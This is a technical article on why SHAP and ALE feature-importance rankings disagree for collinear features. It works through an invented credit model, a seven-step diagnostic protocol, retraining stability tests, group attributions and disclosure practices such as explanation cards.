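The theorem also applies to ALE rankings. ALE importance ranks X₁ first in the model f = X₁ and X₂ first in the model f = X₂, so no single ranking can be faithful to both models. Conditional SHAP also reverses its order between these models, unless the correlation is exactly 1.

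ALE may still be less sensitive to retraining than marginal SHAP, as it was in Zhu and Apley's 100 refitted networks. Caraker and colleagues did not test ALE, but on the Wisconsin data they found that 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. The choice of method can therefore make a large difference, even though no method is immune to instability.

As with SHAP, averaging several models' ALE curves, computed on the same data and bins, gives the ALE curve of the averaged model. Averaging the models X₁ and X₂ therefore gives each feature an importance of 0.5. To isolate a difference between the methods, an analyst must apply both to one fitted model or to the same average.

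### The Bank of England staff simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England tested how well explanations recover the true relationships in simulated data. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and some much stronger pairs.

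They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They then compared the rankings with the order of the true coefficients, using Spearman's correlation to measure the agreement for the top ten features, and repeated this 500 times. With independent features, Spearman's correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, its median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. Features with little or no effect displaced important ones from the top ten.

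Cickovic and Serafino conclude that explanation methods become unreliable under even mild correlation. But their comparison tests both how well the model learns from the data and how well the method explains the model. If a boosted-tree model relies on a feature whose true coefficient is zero because that feature is correlated with a useful one, a faithful explanation should rank it highly. The comparison would count that high ranking as an error in the explanation.

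Linear regression can help separate the steps, because its coefficients show exactly how it uses each feature. With standardised features, marginal SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance should rank the features by the size of the fitted coefficients, whatever the correlations, and LIME should come close. Any large disagreement with the true order would have to come from the fitted coefficients or errors in computing the explanations.

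With 50,000 rows, the fitted coefficients should usually be accurate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.0045 when the features are uncorrelated. For a pair correlated at 0.98, the variance inflation factor is about 25, which raises the standard error to about 0.022. Only features whose true coefficients differ by a few hundredths would then be likely to swap ranks. Linear regression also kept the correct order in Hooker and Mentch's much smaller simulation.

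A large fall in agreement for linear regression would therefore need a specific cause, such as much larger noise, nearly redundant features, almost equal top coefficients, or features on different scales. Cickovic and Serafino do not report the noise level or compare the explanations with the fitted coefficients, so their results can't show which step failed. The results do show that an analyst who reads a model's importance ranking as the order of the true effects can be badly wrong. ALE was not among the four methods, but it also describes the fitted model, so using it would not have avoided this problem.

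## Tests that separate an artefact from model behaviour

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for cases where two attribution methods disagree. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output, compares their value functions and reference data, and measures the approximation error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. The seven steps below extend this protocol to SHAP and ALE rankings of collinear features.

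| Step | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the same model, data, output scale and summary statistic for both methods | The rankings now agree | The original comparison mixed models, scales or summaries |
| 2. Repeat the estimates with new seeds, background data and bins | The order changes between repeats | Estimator artefact |
| 3. Measure dependence and count the SHAP inputs outside the data region | Many inputs fall outside | Possibly odd behaviour where there are no data |
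| 4. Compare marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and ALE | Only conditional SHAP differs | Different target quantities |
| 5. Compare ALE main effects with total effects | Total effects are much larger | Interactions, which the methods count differently |
| 6. Move each collinear feature alone, then both together | A large change occurs only at inputs that no real case has | Odd behaviour where there are no data |
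| 7. Retrain the model | The order changes between models | Retraining has moved the model's reliance |

The rankings may differ for several reasons at once, so after correcting one problem, the analyst should recompute both rankings and keep testing if they still differ.

An invented credit model illustrates the steps. Its output is the log odds that an applicant will default:

f = −I + 0.8D + 0.6L, plus 5 when I > 1 and D > 1.

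Here I is income, D is the debt-to-income ratio and L is loan size, all standard normal. Income and the debt ratio are correlated at −0.9, and loan size is independent of both. Fewer than four applicants in a million have I and D both above 1, so the extra 5 almost never affects a real prediction. The lender's analyst doesn't know this formula and sees only that marginal SHAP ranks the debt ratio first (0.76, against 0.67 for income and 0.48 for loan size), while ALE ranks income first (1.00, against 0.80 for the debt ratio and 0.60 for loan size).

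### Steps 1 and 2: the comparison and the estimates

The lender computed both scores from the same model, applicants and log odds, but summarised SHAP with the mean absolute value and ALE with the standard deviation. Switching SHAP to the root mean square gives 0.99 for the debt ratio, 0.83 for income and 0.60 for loan size. The debt ratio still comes first, so the summary statistic did not cause the disagreement.

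The second step keeps the model fixed and changes only the random parts of the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses separate seeds for training and for explaining, and compares their effects. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, but drawing a new background of 100 rows changed them more on two datasets with about 45,000 records each.

Analysts should compare the rankings from these repeats as well as the SHAP values. In one test on credit records, switching between two random background samples changed an applicant's top feature in 43% of comparisons, although the SHAP values moved only slightly. Those rankings were for single predictions, and a ranking over the whole dataset averages out some of this noise.

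An estimate can be stable across repeated runs and still be wrong. In the same study, a background compressed into clusters gave similar results on every run. But compressing the background had changed the quantity being estimated, so in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the credit records, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background by more than the study's reference level.

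In the invented credit model, the two SHAP scores differ by 0.16. Across random backgrounds, this gap has a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 100 rows and about 0.02 with 1,000 rows, so the SHAP order would rarely change. ALE ranks income ahead with either 20 or 100 bins. Estimation error therefore does not explain why the two methods rank the features differently.

### Step 3: dependence and inputs outside the data region

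A correlation matrix is a reasonable start, but it can miss nonlinear dependence. Scatter plots and measures based on mutual information can reveal more of it.

To check for extrapolation, the analyst records the artificial inputs that SHAP gives to the model and standardises the features. The analyst can then measure the distance to the nearest training case, both for each artificial input and for real cases held out from training. An artificial input counts as outside the data region if its distance exceeds that of, say, 99% of the held-out cases. With many features, one mismatched pair may hardly affect the total distance, so each collinear pair needs its own check. ALE's inputs should get the same test, especially in the wide bins at either end of a feature's range.

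Because income and the debt ratio usually move in opposite directions, their sum I + D stays close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Only 0.3% of real applicants have a sum more than three standard deviations from zero. When SHAP holds one of the two features fixed and fills in the other, 34% of the resulting inputs have a sum that far from zero, and 2.5% have both features above 1.

These figures show that marginal SHAP relies on unrealistic inputs, but not that those inputs distort the scores. Without the extra 5, the same 34% would do no harm, because the formula would be the same outside the data as inside it. The danger is greater if someone has a reason to hide how a model works. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues on models that discriminate against real people but show no bias on artificial inputs, which makes the models' SHAP explanations look harmless.

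### Steps 4 and 5: three methods and two ALE scores

The table compares the scores for the credit model, using root mean squares for SHAP.

| Feature | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | ALE main effect | ALE total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Debt ratio | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loan size | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Here, marginal SHAP disagrees with conditional SHAP and ALE, which both put income ahead. Income's lead under conditional SHAP is narrow enough that a small error in the estimated dependence could reverse it. If conditional SHAP had been the one to disagree, the value function would be the likely cause.

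The main and total effects are equal, so income and the debt ratio do not interact where there are data. Interactions there therefore cannot explain why marginal SHAP and ALE differ. The remaining possible explanation is the model's behaviour outside the data region. With a real tree-based model, the total effect should be computed from connected paths, which are less sensitive to noise than quantile paths.

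### Step 6: moving the features directly

The analyst can test this by changing one applicant's inputs. For example, the applicant might have a high income (I = 1.5), a low debt ratio (D = −1.5) and an average loan. Changing income and debt ratio jointly follows the direction in which the two features vary in the data.

| Change | New input (I, D) | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income alone | (−1.5, −1.5) | +3.0 |
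| Raise the debt ratio alone | (1.5, 1.5) | +7.4 |
| Do both | (−1.5, 1.5) | +5.4 |

The separate changes add up to 10.4, which is 5 more than the joint change. Raising the debt ratio by 0.1 increases the output by 0.08. At that rate, the whole move would increase the output by 2.4, but it increases it by 7.4. The excess of 5 appears at an input that combines a high income with a high debt ratio, a combination that real applicants do not have.

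To confirm the cause, the analyst can replace the outputs in that corner with values that follow the trend in the rest of the data, then recompute SHAP. The scores become 1.00 for income and 0.80 for the debt ratio, the same as the ALE scores. Outputs that hardly affect real predictions had reversed the SHAP ranking, as in the earlier example with an empty corner.

### When SHAP and ALE agree but mislead

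scikit-explain's *Comparing Feature Ranking Methods*, a software guide, suggests that features ranked highly by several methods are "more likely to be robustly important". A model with two nearly identical inputs shows why such agreement can prove little. Let

f = 2X₁(X₁ − X₂),

where X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.999. Since X₁ − X₂ is nearly always close to zero, so is the output. Its standard deviation is about 0.09.

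At x₁ = x₂ = 2, the prediction is 0. In marginal SHAP, the term 2X₁² depends only on X₁ and contributes 2(x₁² − 1), or 6, to that feature's value. The term −2X₁X₂ contributes −(x₁x₂ − 0.999), or about −3, to each feature. The SHAP values are therefore about +3 for X₁ and −3 for X₂.

ALE gives almost the same answer. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is about 2x when both features equal x. Accumulating this slope and centring the curve gives x² − 1, or 3 at x = 2. The slope with respect to x₂ is −2x₁, so the curve for x₂ is about −3 at the same point.

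Both methods give each feature an importance of about 1.4, roughly 16 times the standard deviation of the output. They correctly describe what happens when only one input changes. Raising x₁ alone from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.42 to the output, and raising x₂ alone subtracts 0.40. Raising both leaves the output at 0, which shows the cancellation.

Conditional SHAP reveals it too, scoring both features close to zero because knowing either one hardly changes the expected output. Which result matters depends on how the model is used. An error in one sensor could change a prediction considerably if the two inputs come from separate sensors, but neither input has much practical effect if they always rise and fall together.

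### Step 7: retraining the model

The last step tests whether two features keep the same order across near-equivalent models or only in one fitted model. In a simulated lending pipeline, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted-tree models on data with five correlated income features. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% received a different main reason for rejection depending on the model.

Their multi-model Z-test compares features j and k across M retrained models. Let dᵢ be the importance of j minus the importance of k in model i. If d̄ is the mean of these differences and s is their standard deviation, then

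Z = |d̄| / (s/√M).

Caraker and colleagues treat an order as unreliable if Z is below 1.96. The test works with any importance score, so an analyst can apply it to both SHAP and ALE on the same models. The next table shows the results for the credit model and four retrained versions. Each gap is income's score minus the debt ratio's, and the SHAP scores are root mean squares.

| Model | Income coefficient | Debt-ratio coefficient | Extra output in the corner | SHAP gap | ALE gap |
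|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.00 | 0.80 | 5 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Retrained 1 | −0.98 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Retrained 2 | −1.02 | 0.78 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Retrained 3 | −0.95 | 0.85 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Retrained 4 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 6 | −0.25 | 0.18 |

Z is about 0.8 for SHAP and 7.6 for ALE. The coefficients change little, so the ALE order stays the same. The SHAP order varies mainly because the data do not determine the output in the corner, so each model predicts something different there. In this example, retraining changes the SHAP ranking but does not much change how the model uses the two features for real applicants.

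#### What the Z-test can and cannot show

The Z-test asks whether the average difference between two features is zero. An analyst usually wants to know how often another model would reverse their order. If the differences are roughly normal, this flip rate is

Φ(−|d̄|/s) = Φ(−Z/√M),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The estimate for SHAP in the credit example is 36%. For ALE it is below 0.1%, although five models are too few to establish such a low rate.

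Caraker and colleagues say that a Z of at least 1.96 implies a flip rate of about 2.5% or less, but this doesn't follow from their own formula. At Z = 1.96, the formula gives a flip rate of 19% with five models and 35% with 25. A flip rate of 2.5% requires a Z of about 4.4 with five models and 9.8 with 25. Adding models makes a small average difference easier to detect but doesn't make the next model any less likely to reverse the order.

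Five models also give only a rough estimate of s, so if the true average difference is zero, Z would exceed 1.96 about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The correct 5% cut-off for five models is 2.78.

The validation on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data used 50 models. Z and the flip rate had a correlation of −0.89 across pairs of features. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers come from the same scores, and random scores produced −0.56. Among pairs with Z below 3, where the test is most needed, the correlation was −0.61. All 47 pairs that the test flagged were unstable, but it missed most of the more than 160 pairs that changed order over 10% of the time. The formula would predict this for a cut-off of 1.96 with 50 models.

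The ratio |d̄|/s is a better guide to the flip rate. Across 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, every pair with a ratio above 1.96 had a flip rate below 5%. The formula overstated the instability of the closest pairs, those with ratios below 0.5. It predicted an average flip rate of 40% for them, but the observed rate was 18%.

#### The Feature Stability Index

The Feature Stability Index, which Caraker and colleagues introduced along with DASH, measures how much one feature's SHAP values vary between models:

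FSI = (average standard deviation of the feature's SHAP values across models) / (importance of the feature after averaging the models).

The method calculates the standard deviation for each case and then averages over the cases. For the credit models, the index is about 0.09 for both income and the debt ratio. If the coefficient of loan size varies between 0.58 and 0.62, its index is about 0.03. The index shows that SHAP values for the two collinear features are less stable than those for loan size, but not whether the two features swap ranks or why.

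Simulations by Caraker and colleagues suggest that a high index mostly reflects low importance, since dividing by a small number produces a large index. Spearman's correlation between the index and true importance was about −0.99 at every level of correlation between the features, including zero. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless present a high index as a sign of instability, typically caused by collinearity.

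The index averaged 0.91 for features that had no effect and were not correlated with any others, but only 0.42 for features that had an effect and belonged to groups correlated at 0.9. It is therefore useful for comparing features of similar importance, but a single cut-off for all features would mainly flag the unimportant ones.

### Attribution to groups of features

If the order within a collinear pair is unreliable, an analyst can score the pair as a group, most simply by adding the members' SHAP values for each case before taking absolute values or squares. In the credit model, the SHAP values of income and the debt ratio always add up to −I + 0.8D for real applicants, because the extra output in the corner adds to one value exactly what it subtracts from the other. The group's root mean square is 1.75, compared with 0.60 for loan size.

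Conditional SHAP gives the same group total. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves that this holds whenever two conditions are met:

1. The group enters the model as a separate term, so f = g(group) + h(other features).
2. The group is independent of the other features.

Under either value function, the members' SHAP values then add up to g minus its average. The two functions may divide this total differently among the members, but features outside the group do not change it.

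#### When the group totals differ

If the group interacts with another feature, the sums can differ even when the group is independent of that feature. The same paper uses f = X₂X₃, with X₁ and X₂ in one group and X₃ on its own. X₁ does not appear in the function. If X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and all three features equal 2, the prediction is 4. Marginal SHAP gives 2 to the group and 2 to X₃, while conditional SHAP gives 1.4 to the group and 2.6 to X₃.

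The difference comes from coalitions that contain only part of the group. In conditional SHAP, knowing X₁ reveals much of X₂, so X₃ can add 3.6 to the expected output when only X₁ is known. Treating the group as one player removes these partial coalitions, and marginal and conditional SHAP then both give 2 to the group and 2 to X₃. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) notes that the marginal and conditional value functions are the same in this game between groups if the groups are independent.

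The groups still need to be independent of each other. If loan size were correlated with income, conditional SHAP could move credit from one group to the other, just as it does between single features. *groupShapley* (2021) also treats groups as players, and its theorems require additivity and independence between groups.

#### Dividing a group's credit with Owen values

The Owen value divides a group's credit among its members by averaging over the arrival orders that keep each group's members together. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes it as applying Shapley's rule again within each group.

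For f = X₂X₃, the allowed orders are 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. The conditional version gives 0.9 to X₁, 1.1 to X₂ and 2 to X₃, while the marginal version gives 0, 2 and 2. The group's total Owen value is therefore the same under both versions in this example, but how X₁ and X₂ rank still depends on the value function.

ALE can give a similar group score. If the model is additive near the data, the analyst adds the members' ALE curves case by case and takes the standard deviation of the sum, which is again 1.75 for the credit pair. Interactions within the group would also require a joint ALE surface. In the cancelling example, the two ALE curves add up to almost zero, as do the two SHAP values. The report should keep the individual scores because a group score near zero can hide large opposing effects.

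#### Choosing the groups

Feature groups should reflect dependence in the data, and the analyst should choose them before looking at the importance rankings. Otherwise, the analyst could easily combine features until a preferred group ranked first.

Pearson's correlation can produce the wrong groups. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* simulated seven features in three independent groups. Four features were related by a straight line, a parabola and a sine wave, two lay close to a circle, and one was independent of the rest. Clustering based on mutual information recovered all three groups. At a similar threshold, clustering based on correlation grouped only the two linearly related features.

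The analyst still has to choose the threshold for grouping features. A strict threshold may leave dependent features in different groups, so that the marginal and conditional totals differ. If the threshold is loose, the result may be a single large group, from which the analyst learns little about the model. Repeating the analysis at two or three thresholds shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

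### Scores that adjust for correlation

Some methods try to correct the importance of each feature instead of scoring a group. Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, remove the linear relationship between the feature they are scoring, Xⱼ, and every other numerical feature in the coalition. They replace Xₖ with

Xₖ − [cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ)/var(Xⱼ)] Xⱼ,

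which is uncorrelated with Xⱼ.

One test on a house-price dataset involved adding a near-duplicate of one feature and retraining. For one house, the feature's ordinary SHAP value in a random forest was −211 before the change. Afterwards, the feature and its duplicate received −108 and −102. Their adjusted SHAP values were −214 and −210, so each received about as much credit as the original feature had alone.

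Dividing the value between the two features correctly describes a forest that uses both, although Basu and Maji regard this ordinary result as a fault. Their adjusted scores count the same contribution twice and, as the paper acknowledges, are not additive. The scores roughly estimate how important a feature would have been in a model trained without its twin. Retraining without the twin measures this more directly.

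The adjustment also creates unrealistic inputs. For the applicant with I = 1.5 and D = −1.5, scoring income changes the debt ratio to −0.15, so I + D becomes 1.35, about three standard deviations from its mean. The formula does not explain the doubling in general, either. In a linear model, if both inputs that the algorithm compares receive the same adjustment, it cancels out and leaves the ordinary SHAP value.

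*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (Salih, 2024) proposes a score called Additive Effects of Collinearity. The score is the coefficient from a regression of the outcome on one feature, multiplied by a sum of coefficients from regressions of the features on one another. The calculation never uses the fitted model's predictions, so two models that use the features differently would get the same scores. The method therefore can't explain why SHAP and ALE disagree about either model.

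Salih compared this score with SHAP on four datasets by repeatedly removing the top feature and measuring how much the remaining ranking changed. The new score's ranking changed less on all four, for example 0.20 against 0.34 on the wine quality data, where 0 means no change. But stability under removal does not show that a ranking describes the model or the data, because an alphabetical list of the features would score 0 on this test.

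The coefficients also depend on the units of measurement, which may be why density ranked first for wine quality. Density varies so little between wines that its coefficient per unit is likely to be very large. Neither adjusted score can replace the seven steps.

### What to disclose

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports. In one example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient. The card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, which shows whether this value is typical.

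The card also shows how the prediction changes when a patient's age changes and their other features stay fixed. An envelope around the SHAP plot marks the largest and smallest changes among all patients in the region. In one example, SHAP values rose with age even though raising the patient's age lowered the prediction. A wide envelope means the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age.

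A further test checks whether the model is nearly additive in the region. For each feature, it measures the variance of that feature's SHAP values among patients with the same value of the feature. Günther and colleagues prove that if this variance is at most ε for all d features, an additive model can approximate f in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With 30 features and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.9, which would be large for most log-odds models.

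For collinear features, the card should also plot the effect of moving the features together. Changing one feature at a time would not reveal the cancellation in 2X₁(X₁ − X₂), because the results agree with SHAP. The card should also mark any part of a plot that lies outside the data region.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the model and its output, the grouping of features, the reference data, the value function, the sampling method, the mathematical properties, the approximation error, two kinds of validation and the known failure modes. A comparison with ALE should add the number of bins, the choice between main and total effects, and the summary statistic for each method.

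Their example report also concerns a credit model, in which income and the debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71. It warns that marginal SHAP gives too little credit to the pair's joint effect, but if the pair is independent of the other features and enters the model as a separate term, its SHAP values add up to exactly that effect.

For retrained models, Caraker and colleagues recommend naming the correlated group, giving the estimated flip rate and describing the group's members as interchangeable. Calling them interchangeable goes too far for a deployed model, which may respond very differently to errors in two features that are interchangeable in training.

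Günther and colleagues argue that explanation cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The article applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. The Act does not mention explanation cards, and technical standards are still in development.

A disclosure for the invented credit model could read as follows:

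Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of −0.9. Together they affect the predicted log odds of default about three times as much as loan size does (1.75 against 0.60). For inputs close to those of real applicants, the model responds slightly more to income than to the debt ratio. Marginal SHAP reverses this order because the model predicts unusually high risk for people with both a high income and a high debt ratio, a combination almost absent from the data. Retraining the model four times changed the SHAP order in some versions but the ALE order in none.
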